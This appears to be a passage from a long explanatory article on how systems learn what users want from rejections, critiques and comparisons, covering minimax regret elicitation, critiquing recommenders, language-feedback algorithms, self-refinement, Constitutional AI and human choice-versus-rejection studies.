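| User's threshold | What rejecting A shows | Flat with the smallest maximum regret | Its maximum regret |
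|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | w is below 0.14 | B | 0 |
| 0.55 | w is below 0.5 | B | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | w is below 0.71 | C | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | Nothing about w | C | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.55, the rejection is as useful as the comparison with B. With a threshold of 0.95, the user rejects A whatever w is, because A is never worth more than 0.9. That user also rejects B and C, so the loop runs out of flats before the producer learns anything about w. A producer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell which row of the table applies.

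Acceptance has a similar problem. A user with a threshold of 0.55 accepts C whatever w is. If this user cares only about the commute, B is worth 0.8 and C only 0.6, but the loop ends as soon as the producer shows C. The loop finds a flat that is good enough for the user, but it may be much worse than the best one available.

One way to avoid this problem is to state the threshold in the question. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, use "bound queries", which ask whether an option's utility is above a given number q. Few people could answer that directly, so the system offers a choice between the option and a gamble that gives the best possible option with probability q and the worst otherwise. If the best is worth 1 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth q, so a user who prefers the gamble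 values the option at less than q. Rejecting the option therefore has a definite meaning, but the user has to think about probabilities to do it.

### Asking only what could change the choice

In Boutilier and colleagues' procedure, the system calculates the minimax regret, asks a question, removes the utility functions that contradict the answer, and repeats until the regret falls below a chosen level.

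They compare several ways of choosing the question. In "halve largest gap", each question takes the unknown number with the widest range and splits that range in half. If there are n unknown numbers and m is the sum of the widest ranges in each part of the utility function, this method is guaranteed to bring the regret down to ε after about n log2(m/ε) questions. In the "current solution" strategy, the questions concern only the option that would be recommended now and the rival that could make that recommendation look worst.

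For the three flats, the current recommendation is C, which does worst for a user who cares only about price and would be better off with A. Boutilier and colleagues describe, but do not test, a version of the strategy that uses comparisons. It would therefore ask the user to choose between C and A. If the user prefers A, then w is above 0.57 and A is certainly the best flat. If the user prefers C, the recommendation changes to B, which is at most 0.09 below the best flat, even though the user has said nothing about B.

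In tests with simulated users, the current solution strategy did much better than halving the largest gap, which wasted questions on combinations of features that no product had. On a car rental problem with 150 unknown numbers, the current solution strategy cut regret from 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% in 80 questions. On a real estate problem, it cut regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. These interviews were long, but they ended well before every number was known precisely.

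Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, tried to make the questions easier to answer. People can meaningfully compare options with no more than five or six features, so most of their questions concern a few features and hold the others fixed. On a car rental problem with 61 billion possible configurations, such questions cut the regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 rounds. Simple comparisons were most useful in the first ten rounds or so. Only strategies that also asked about complete cars reduced the regret to zero.

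A system can also learn from the options it recommends. Viappiani and Boutilier found that, under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from. A producer that shows three well-chosen drafts and asks for a favourite may therefore be able to learn from the answer without showing worse drafts.

These procedures need numerical utilities, because a ranking alone doesn't show how much worse one option is than another. If the producer knew only that C might be better than B, it couldn't tell whether another question was worth the user's time.

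The simulated users in these experiments always answered accurately. The strategies of Boutilier and colleagues never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. This avoids wasted questions, but it also means that a mistake never shows up as a contradiction. Suppose a user with a weight of 0.9 misreads the descriptions of the flats and picks B over A. The producer recommends B and calculates that B is worth at most 0.05 less than the best flat. In fact, B is worth 0.35 to this user and A is worth 0.83.

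### Dividing items without learning what they are worth

*Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) connects this approach to learning theory. It studies auctions in which the value of a bundle can differ from the sum of its parts, as with a left shoe and a right shoe. Asking how much a bidder would pay for a bundle is like a learner asking for the value of an unknown function on one input. But the learner has to reproduce the whole function, while the auctioneer only needs to find the division of the items with the greatest total value.

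In one of their examples, a collector would pay $100 for a full set of items but no more than $50 if any item were missing. A rival would pay at most $50 for anything. No division of the items can be worth more than $100 in total, so the auctioneer can give everything to the collector. With 20 items, the auctioneer can establish this in 22 questions by asking the collector to value the full set and each of the 20 sets missing one item, and asking the rival to value the full set. This assumes that removing items never makes a bundle more valuable. Describing the collector's preferences completely would require values for 1,048,575 bundles.

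The gap can be large even when the preferences are simple to describe. Suppose each of two bidders is happy with any bundle of at least a certain size, except one bundle of exactly that size. With 16 items, finding the best division takes only eight questions, but learning a bidder's preferences exactly can take at least 11,440, because the auctioneer has to find the exception.

The auctioneer finds the bundle size that one bidder needs by repeatedly halving the range, then finds two bundles of that size that satisfy this bidder. It asks the other bidder about the items not in the first bundle. If the answer is "no", either these items are too few, in which case no division can satisfy both bidders, or they happen to be the other bidder's exception. The second bundle gives the best possible division in both cases, so the auctioneer doesn't need to know why the bidder said "no".

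Elicitation can still be extremely slow. Blum and colleagues arrange the items in a square grid, say 20 by 20. One bidder is happy with any complete row and the other with any complete column. These wishes conflict because every row shares an item with every column. The auctioneer then tosses a coin for each item, and the first bidder would also be happy with all the heads and the second with all the tails. This division satisfies both bidders, but someone who doesn't know how the coins fell needs about half a million questions on average to find it. Any question whose answer isn't already known has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a yes.

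In another of their examples, a long search barely improves the result. Ten items have basic values of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and each bidder has one secret bundle that is worth half a point more than its basic value. Finding the best division can take 1,023 questions, because each answer may rule out only one bundle. But every division is worth between 1,023 and 1,024 points, so an auctioneer who asks nothing gets within 0.1% of the best. In the grid example, by contrast, missing the right division leaves one of the two bidders with nothing they want.

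Blum and colleagues' hard cases are worst cases. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, found that all the methods they studied collected a fraction of the bidders' full preferences that shrank toward zero as the number of items grew.

### "Like this, but cheaper"

Critiquing recommenders let people respond to a product with a request such as "cheaper" or "bigger", which gives the system more information than a bare rejection. But the system can waste this information if it doesn't keep track of earlier critiques.

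*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) describes a student who would be happiest with an unfurnished studio that costs 600 francs and is five minutes from the university. At first the student mentions only a low rent, and the tool shows a furnished room for 400 francs. The student asks for something unfurnished and gets an apartment for 600 francs, 14 minutes away. When the student asks for something within ten minutes, the tool shows the most similar match, an apartment for 800 francs. The student objects to the price, so the tool goes back to the apartment that was too far away.

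This tool uses only the latest critique and can repeat the cycle forever without showing the studio. A tool that stores what the student has asked for reaches the studio after two critiques.

*Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems* (Chen and Pu, 2010) reports that, in earlier trials, users needed an average of 29 rounds when each critique concerned one feature, but only 6 when they actively chose critiques that combined several, such as "cheaper, with a slower processor". Remembering past critiques reduced the number of rounds by up to another 34%.

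Researchers also measure decision accuracy, because a shorter search isn't necessarily better. Decision accuracy is the share of people who keep the product they first chose after they see the whole catalogue and can switch. In *Hybrid Critiquing-based Recommender Systems* (2007), Chen and Pu used this measure with 36 volunteers who looked for a tablet computer or a digital camera. Half could only pick from critiques the system listed, while the others could also write their own.

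| | Listed critiques only | Listed critiques and their own |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds | 11.06 | 4.61 |
| Average time | 5 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Kept their choice after seeing everything | 6 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Average confidence in their choice, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

In the first group, every search ended with a choice, but two-thirds of the users then found something they liked better in a catalogue of at most 64 products. Before seeing the catalogue, they had rated their confidence only half a point lower than the other group had. Seeing the full range may have changed what some of them wanted.

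The second group's advantage may not come entirely from writing their own critiques. That group also saw several products after each critique, while the first group saw one. *Interaction design guidelines on critiquing-based recommender systems* found that letting people choose which of several products to critique improves decision accuracy by itself.

Showing only the closest matches can also keep users from mentioning something they care about. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. The best matches may all weigh about three kilograms, so the user never sees that lighter ones exist and never mentions weight. Their tool therefore also suggests options that would become attractive if the user had an unstated preference. In a study with 40 people, this raised decision accuracy by up to 78% with about the same effort.

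They also argue against asking about every feature. If the tool asks the student to choose between a room, a studio and an apartment, the student may say "apartment" only because apartments are usually unfurnished. The tool would then move away from the studio the student would have liked best.

### Language models that ask

Most of these methods need a list of features drawn up in advance, but a language model can ask about anything in ordinary words. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a model that interviews users before another assistant helps them with a task. The interviewer is instructed to ask one question per turn, up to a fixed number, and to offer easy choices such as "brief/moderate/detailed". It then writes a profile that gives each preference a value from 1 to 5, along with what the user said to support it. The profile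 omits anything the user has no strong preference about.

This interview stops when the questions run out, whether or not the remaining uncertainty matters for the task. Ratings may also leave out the trade-offs between preferences. If a user rates both a low price and a short commute 5 out of 5, the assistant still can't tell whether to recommend A or B.

When the user's stated preferences don't settle the choice, a model can ask another question, relax a requirement or act on what it knows, the three options in the title of *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026). Minimax regret can help it choose between asking and acting. Another question about the flats is probably worthwhile if the possible shortfall is 0.3, but may not be if it is 0.05.

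### New options and higher stakes

What is known about a user's preferences may be enough for one choice but not for the next. Suppose the user has preferred B to A, and then a new flat, D, comes on the market, scoring 1.0 on price and 0.55 on commute. B could now be as much as 0.225 below the best flat, so the minimax regret rule switches its recommendation to C, which could be at most 0.2 below. The rule doesn't recommend D, and nothing the user said about B or C has changed. Adding an option can therefore change the choice between the others, a weakness of minimax regret that Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge.

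In this case, the user only has to compare B with D to show which of the four flats is best. Other changes need no new question. For example, if someone else had rented B before D appeared, the user's first answer would already have shown that C was better than A.

Higher stakes can also make an old answer inadequate. If the difference between utilities of 0 and 1 is worth $1,000 to someone renting for the summer, a shortfall of 0.05 costs at most $50. If the same difference is worth $200,000 to someone buying a home, the shortfall could cost $10,000, and a few more questions would be worth the time.

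A producer can calculate these losses only for the features it knows about. Suppose B is above a nightclub, and the user rejects it because of the noise. A producer that considers only price and commute may infer that the user cares more about price, and offer A instead, with its long commute.

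## Rejections that come with reasons

If the user who rejected flat B had said it was too noisy, the producer would have learned about a feature it had not considered and could have skipped every other flat above a nightclub. A reason rules out every output with the same fault. In the slide deck example, "It needs page numbers" rules out the 512 of the 1,024 combinations that lack them, while a bare "no" rules out only one.

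### How much a reason can save

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a producer that gets feedback in ordinary language and never sees a score. Each candidate intent is a text that describes what the user wants in enough detail to determine the score of every output. The producer can check whether a candidate is compatible with the feedback so far, but a compatible candidate may still be wrong.

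They measure the difficulty of a task by its "transfer eluder dimension". After the producer has had feedback on several outputs, another output is still open if two candidates give it clearly different scores, even though the feedback one candidate would produce on the earlier outputs also fits the other. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every output is still open when its turn comes. If the dimension is small, feedback on a few outputs settles the scores of all the rest. The dimension is infinite if the feedback is random text.

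For example, suppose the user wants a solution with L steps, each step has s possible versions, and only one combination is right. The table shows how the dimension grows for four kinds of feedback. The last column gives the most rejections a careful producer could need when L = 10 and s = 4.

| Feedback on a wrong attempt | Growth of the dimension | Most rejections for 10 steps, 4 versions |
|---|---|---|
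| "Wrong" | s^L | 1,048,575 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | s × L | 30 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 10 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

With a bare "no", the producer may have to try every combination. If the rejection also says that the first mistake is in step four, then steps one to three are right, and the producer can keep them and change only step four. Each step then takes at most three rejections. The saving is exponential in the number of steps, but only if the producer can fix one step without disturbing the others. That may not be possible for a letter with the wrong tone, because the problem may not lie in any single step.

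Xu and colleagues prove that, by this measure, learning from reasons is never harder than learning from scores if the feedback separates any two candidates at least as well as their scores would. They also give an algorithm, HELiX, which keeps only the candidates that fit the feedback. If one output is best under all of these candidates, HELiX chooses it. Otherwise, it tries the output with the highest score under any remaining candidate.

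Like the minimax regret methods, HELiX can therefore stop exploring before it has identified the intent. The transfer eluder dimension does not account for this early stopping. If the user names the best output, the task is over at once, but the dimension can still be infinite because the scores of the other outputs remain unknown.

The guarantee for HELiX assumes that the true intent is among the candidates and that the producer can tell which candidates the feedback counts against. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version of HELiX that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose and score candidates did better than the same model reasoning once before each move. It is still uncertain whether language models can reliably propose candidates that are varied and faithful to the feedback.

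### Testing a reason before adopting it

A misread reason can do more damage than a bare "no", because it rules out many outputs at once. TRACE, the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, therefore treats a requirement named in feedback as a guess to test. It starts with no adopted requirements and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a requirement to test. If the feedback has named any that are still untested, take one of those. Otherwise pick one at random from a list of possible requirements.
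2. Show the user an output that meets this requirement and all the adopted ones.
3. If the reply contradicts any of these requirements, set the new one aside. If it doesn't, show another such output, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the new requirement survives every round, adopt it.

A complaint about something other than the requirement being tested doesn't count as a contradiction. If TRACE is testing "from the 1980s", the reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts it, but "I wanted a comedy" only adds "comedy" to the requirements to test next. At the end, TRACE returns an output that meets all the adopted requirements.

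In one run, a simulated user wanted 1980s TV sports programmes, and the list held 36 possible requirements. TRACE first tested "film". The user replied that the suggestions were not all TV shows, not all about sport and not from the 80s, so TRACE dropped "film" after one round. It then tested "TV show", "80s" and "sport" for 15 rounds each and adopted all three. The run took 46 rounds, more than most real users would have the patience for, although the user had mentioned all three requirements in the first reply.

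### With and without named faults

Li and colleagues compare two versions of TRACE. One uses feedback only to detect contradictions, so it has to guess which requirement to test next. The other also uses the requirements that the feedback names. Let H be the number of possible requirements on the list and K the number that the user really has. Let p be the lowest probability that a reply contradicting the tested requirements also names a true requirement that is still missing. To find an output that meets all the user's requirements with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to run

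H ln(2K/δ) tests without names, or (64/p)(K + ln(4/δ)) tests with them.

Each test takes several rounds, and the number of rounds per test grows only slowly with the number of tests. Suppose the user has three requirements, δ is 0.05 and p is 1. With 10,000 possible requirements, the guarantee needs 47,875 tests without names and 473 with them. With 36 possible requirements, it needs 173 without names and still 473 with them. The formulas show how the number of tests grows, but they are a poor guide to which version is faster on a short list.

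Both guarantees assume that the user's requirements are on the list and that the producer can generate outputs to fit any possible combination of listed requirements. They also assume that the user never contradicts a set of requirements that allows a best output, and that in each round the user has some minimum chance of contradicting a set that excludes every best output. That chance could be zero for a user who mentions what is missing but never objects to a wrong addition.

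The guarantee for named faults also assumes that the feedback never names a false requirement and that every wrong requirement on the list conflicts with the true ones. "Film" conflicts with "TV show", but "less than an hour long" may not, since some sports programmes are short and the user may not care about length. If the list contains harmless extras like this, the producer can use many tests adopting them, and the K/p guarantee no longer applies.

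The guarantee without names allows TRACE to adopt harmless extra requirements that the user never had. TRACE can still generate a valid output, one the user wants, without identifying the user's intent.

### Codes, films and false reasons

In a version of Mastermind, the producer had to find a hidden code with three positions. Each possible requirement specified the colour of one position, so adding colours lengthened the list while K stayed at three. Each version allowed up to 80 tests per game.

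| Possible requirements | Success without names | Success with names | Average tests without names | Average tests with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (3 colours) | 100% | 100% | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| 18 (6 colours) | 100% | 100% | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| 30 (10 colours) | 98% | 100% | 29.4 | 6.8 |
| 45 (15 colours) | 88% | 100% | 45.4 | 10.5 |
| 60 (20 colours) | 74% | 99% | 50.8 | 18.1 |

Although K didn't change, the number of tests also rose with names, probably because p fell. The feedback marked each position as exact, present or absent, and with more colours a guess is less likely to reveal the right colour for a position.

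A film recommendation task is closer to an ordinary request. Simulated users had hidden preferences about type, period, genre and age restriction, and the producer showed them three titles at a time. With its usual settings, TRACE returned a suitable list for 51% of users when it wasn't given names and 90% when it was.

Li and colleagues then limited how many lists each method could show. With names, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time with 20 lists and 86% with 60. The best method that only prompted a language model with the same feedback succeeded 42% and 48% of the time, respectively. These methods all used Qwen3-4B, a small model, so a stronger one might narrow the gap. When TRACE tested each requirement only once, its success rate fell to 65%, but it needed fewer than five rounds on average.

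To test the effect of false reasons, the researchers replaced some named requirements with wrong ones of the same kind, such as the wrong decade. They compared TRACE with the best of several methods that immediately adopted every named requirement.

| Named requirements replaced | TRACE | Adopting at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

TRACE had an advantage here because the false reasons affected only its choice of what to test. Fixed rules still detected contradictions in the users' replies, which followed simple templates. When a language model replaced these rules in the version without names, success fell from 51% to 12% or less. Testing protects against a false reason only if the producer interprets the replies correctly, and real users' replies can be much more ambiguous than these templates.

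Finding the requirements also doesn't ensure that the producer can meet them. In a travel-planning task with 50 requests, TRACE adopted all of the user's stated requirements 84% of the time when Qwen3-4B wrote the plans and 86% of the time when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. But only 16% of Qwen's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek's.

### Acting on a correct critique

The argument for convergence depends on the producer abandoning what the user has ruled out, which a language model may not do. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models nine sets of questions and up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer. After each mistake, a second model that had the right answer wrote a critique that did not reveal it. For comparison, in some runs the models received only a message that the answer was wrong.

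The critiques helped considerably. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with critiques, 26.7 percentage points more than with bare rejections. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. But every model stopped improving short of the score it would have reached by acting on all the sound critiques. Most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds.

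Bad critiques explain only some of these failures. On four of the question sets, another model classified the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not solved after ten attempts. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them to Sonnet's failure to follow clear and accurate feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of the classifications.

In multiple-choice tests, models often repeated the same one or two wrong options. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would reach the correct one after at most three rejections, even without reasons. To prevent repeats, the researchers generated 25 answers at a time and discarded any that had already failed. This improved results, but they still fell short of the target. Neither the model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the subject explained the problem.

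A critique from a model may be wrong or incomplete, so Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used programs as critics. Each task set requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count, words that must appear in certain positions, or a fixed number of sentences without forbidden words. After every draft, the program listed all the remaining faults. The study covered 19 models, with 480 tasks of each kind and up to eight revisions. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of tasks completed:

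| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Acting on exact feedback of this kind is now nearly a solved problem for the strongest models. Among the others, size didn't predict performance well. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen3 32B, which has about four times as many parameters. It also did much better than three other models of modest size when starting from the same draft as they did, so its advantage didn't come from writing better first drafts.

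When the program requested changes ranging from ten words fewer to twenty words more, Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical revision left the word count unchanged. Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, exactly repeated an earlier draft. Runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later.

A user whose chatbot is stuck might start a new chat with the latest draft. Jiang and colleagues tested something similar by deleting everything from the conversation except the task, the current draft and the feedback on it. On exact-length tasks where the models had begun to repeat themselves, this made Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B over 40 percentage points more likely to produce something new in the next revision. But the final success rate rose only from about 11% to 22% for Llama and from about 3% to 8% for GLM. For some other models and tasks, deleting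 the conversation made repetition more likely.

These tasks leave no doubt about what counts as right. With a real user, the producer may follow a critique exactly and still miss something the user wanted but didn't mention.

### A model that criticises its own drafts

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) replaces the outside critic with the same language model that wrote the draft. The model writes feedback on its draft, then revises the draft using all the earlier drafts and feedback. This loop doesn't change the model's weights, and it ends after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback indicates that no more changes are necessary.

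Across seven tasks, this improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words or ideas, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Specific feedback worked better than generic feedback. When reversing the sentiment of a review, the model scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without any feedback.

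In mathematics, GPT-4 improved by only 0.2 points, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models often failed to detect their own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, so the loop usually accepted the answer whether or not it was right. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain was more than five points.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared self-revision with answering again. They showed five models their own first answers and asked them to agree or disagree. One task was to pick which of four explanations led to a given answer to a mathematics question. On this task, four models did no better or worse when revising than when answering again, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. On another task, working out a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, revision made all five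 models less accurate.

People given the same instructions improved on both tasks. Their average accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 83% to 88%. The instruction to agree or disagree seems to have caused part of the models' loss on the film ratings, because that loss was smaller with a prompt to change an answer only if they found a specific error.

In runs of up to five revisions on the mathematics questions, any gain in information came almost entirely from the first revision. Most of the models in the study are now old, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also lost a little accuracy when they revised. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved from 53.0% to 54.8% on a third task, about the order of events.

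Tao and colleagues also told the models whether each first answer was right. This raised accuracy, but partly because it stopped the models from changing right answers. After a wrong answer, guessing at random among the other three explanations would succeed a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17%, which is worse than guessing.

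The paper argues that these results occur because a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading what it has already written. This claim is too strong for some tasks. A mathematics problem determines its answer, so a model can find a mistake by working further, without any new information. Similarly, a model can check a draft against a list of words the user supplied, which may be why *Self-Refine* did well on that task.

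The argument is much stronger when the request doesn't fully specify the intent. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates and doesn't mention that every 0 marks a missing measurement. The model can reread its program many times and improve the speed or style, but nothing in the program or the request shows that the repeated zeros should stay.

### Whose intent the critic applies

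A model's critiques can also become training data. When training only penalizes an output, the model's prior determines what replaces it, whereas critique-and-revise training supplies a replacement. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to make an assistant less harmful. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and trained the assistant in two stages.

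In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers requests designed to draw out harmful replies. The model then criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle from the constitution and rewrites the answer to remove the fault. It can repeat this several times with different principles. The researchers train a language model to imitate the final answers. For example, when a person asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommends an app. It then points out that this invades the neighbour's privacy and rewrites its answer to advise against it.

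In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices, along with human judgements about which answers are more helpful, are used to train a preference model that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. No person labels any answer as harmful or harmless. Crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants found the new one less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels.

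The person in the wifi example wanted instructions and got a refusal. This loop deliberately moves away from the requester's intent and towards that of Bai and colleagues, who wrote the constitution. They acknowledge that they chose the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research, and they recommend that a wider group of people help write future versions. They also argue that every developer of a general AI system has to choose some principles, even if those principles remain hidden.

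The result also depends on how the model interprets those principles. If it understands "harmful" too broadly, its critiques, revisions and choices between answers may all contain the same error, and more rounds won't correct it. Whoever wrote the constitution would have to notice the problem in the finished assistant. The crowdworkers' comparisons provide some check, because they don't depend on the model's judgements.

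More recent methods train the critic too. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) work on creative writing and research reports, where no program can check the answer. They first found that larger critics wrote critiques that looked better but hardly improved the revisions. When given the same critique, a larger reviser followed it more closely and improved the text more. A critique can be correct but still too difficult for a particular model to carry out.

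They therefore reward a critic for what its critique achieves. The critic writes several critiques of the same draft, and the writing model revises the draft once for each. A judge model then examines the request, draft, critique and revision. It gives the critique a high score if it found a real weakness, the writing model followed it and that aspect of the text improved. Training makes high-scoring critiques more likely, and the writing model then learns to prefer successful revisions to its original drafts. The two models take turns, so the critic can adapt as the writing model improves.

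An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way was more useful than an untrained one with 120 billion parameters. Training both the critic and the writer raised the writer's score on WritingBench from 72.33 to 76.72.

The person who asks for a text doesn't take part in this training, so the judge model's idea of a real weakness replaces that person's intent. If the judge model counts plain writing as a weakness, the critic learns to ask for ornament and the writer learns to supply it. Someone who wanted a plain letter would then have to reject ornament that the writer had been trained to add.

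## How people reject and correct in practice

The third premise of the argument for convergence is that the user rejects all and only the outputs that miss the intent. People are less consistent than a program that counts words, and their answers can depend on the wording of the question. Even a correct rejection helps only if the producer understands it. Much of the research uses simulated users, usually language models, instead of people, so it matters which kind each result comes from.

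### Choosing one option and rejecting the other

Asking someone which of two drafts to keep should lead to the same result as asking which to drop. The psychologist Eldar Shafir tested this kind of equivalence with eight imaginary decisions in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993). In one, participants acted as jurors in a custody case. Parent A was unremarkable, with an average income and a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Some participants decided which parent should get custody, and others decided which should be denied it.

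Most participants picked Parent B on both questions, with 64% awarding B custody and 55% denying it. If the questions were equivalent, these figures would total 100%, not 119%. B would get the child 64% of the time under one wording and 45% under the other. Shafir argued that people look for strengths when they choose and weaknesses when they reject, and that B has more of both. All eight problems in the 1993 study showed the same pattern.

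Later attempts to repeat the result mostly failed. The Many Labs 2 project gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries. It found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight problems to 1,026 people online. Two problems, both about lotteries, gave much the same result as in 1993, two gave the opposite result, and four showed no effect.

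Shafir and Cheek (2024) reply in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* that the descriptions no longer mean what they did. People they asked to rate each trait from −5 to 5 gave "average working hours" a 2.0 and "relatively stable social life" a 2.6, so Parent A now looks rather good. They wrote two new versions with traits chosen to restore the original contrast, and both produced the effect.

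| Version of the custody problem | Award custody to B | Deny custody to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1993 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Same wording, 2021 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 101.8% |
| First new version, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Second new version, 2024 | 67% | 52% | 119% |

The ratings from 1993 no longer exist, so nobody can check directly how much the traits' meaning has changed. Chandrashekar and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, called accentuation, and found support for it. Under this explanation, people feel a greater need to justify choosing than rejecting, so they give differences more weight when they choose. An option that is better overall therefore does better when people choose than when they reject, and the opposite is true of an option that is worse overall.

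The two explanations predict different results for a voting problem in which most people disliked the candidate with the more pronounced strengths and weaknesses. In 2021, 9% of participants chose this candidate, but 29% kept the candidate when they had to reject one of the two, as accentuation predicts. In 1993, 21% chose the candidate and 8% kept the candidate, which fits Shafir's account instead. A 2024 commentary, *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, supports accentuation.

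These experiments always showed people at least two options, whereas a rejection loop often shows one, so the results don't measure how often users of a loop reject the wrong thing. But they do suggest that it's risky for a producer to treat "drop this one" as if it meant "the other one is better". The risk is probably greatest for a draft with obvious strengths and obvious flaws.

### "Not interested" on YouTube

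Recommenders collect bare rejections from real people on a huge scale. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers shared data on how YouTube responded when they used its controls. The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say* reports that the data covered more than 567 million recommendations. The study included a randomised test and counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the user had already rejected. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* gives the example that after someone clicks "Not interested" on an anti-vaccine video, a cat video would be a good recommendation and another anti-vaccine video a bad one.

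Engadget lists the share of unwanted recommendations that each control prevented:

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

So a user who relied on "Not interested" would still get almost 90% of the recommendations they were trying to avoid. Participants' accounts were more mixed. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, 39.3% noticed no change, 27.6% said the unwanted videos stopped, and 23% said the videos stopped but later came back.

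The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", also has the clearest scope. It identifies exactly which videos to exclude, while a click on "Not interested" doesn't show whether the user objected to the topic, the presenter or that one video. This may explain part of the difference in effectiveness. But Mozilla studied YouTube from the outside, so it couldn't see whether the system misinterpreted the clicks or gave more weight to other signals, such as what people watched next. Similarity to a rejected video is also an imperfect measure of whether a recommendation is unwanted, since someone who rejects one cooking video may be glad to see another. YouTube may have changed its system since 2022.

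### Longer conversations and failure

People can say much more to a chatbot than to a recommender. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 college students to report on their ordinary use of ChatGPT for two weeks. For each conversation, the students explained what they had wanted and how it had gone. The researchers analysed 194 conversations and counted each as a failure only if the student's comments or rating showed that the goal had not been met.

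Students sent at least one follow-up in 61.5% of the conversations. Those conversations failed 30.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for single-prompt conversations. Failed conversations had an average of 6.1 prompts, while successful ones had 3.1.

The study's higher failure rate for longer conversations doesn't show that iteration causes failure, because a bad first answer is itself a reason to write again. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for something, and the first answer is right for 35 of them, who stop there. Of the other 65, five give up and 60 write again, and 42 of those 60 then get a right answer. So 18 of the 60 longer conversations fail (30%), as do 5 of the 40 short ones (12.5%). These rates are close to the study's, even though the follow-ups in this example only helped, reducing the number of failures from 65 to 23.

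Follow-up and failure rates also varied by type of task. Students sent follow-ups in 80% of coding conversations, and 32% of those conversations failed. They sent follow-ups in 69% of planning and advice conversations, and 11.5% of those failed. Students chose which conversations to report, so the sample may overrepresent memorable successes and failures.

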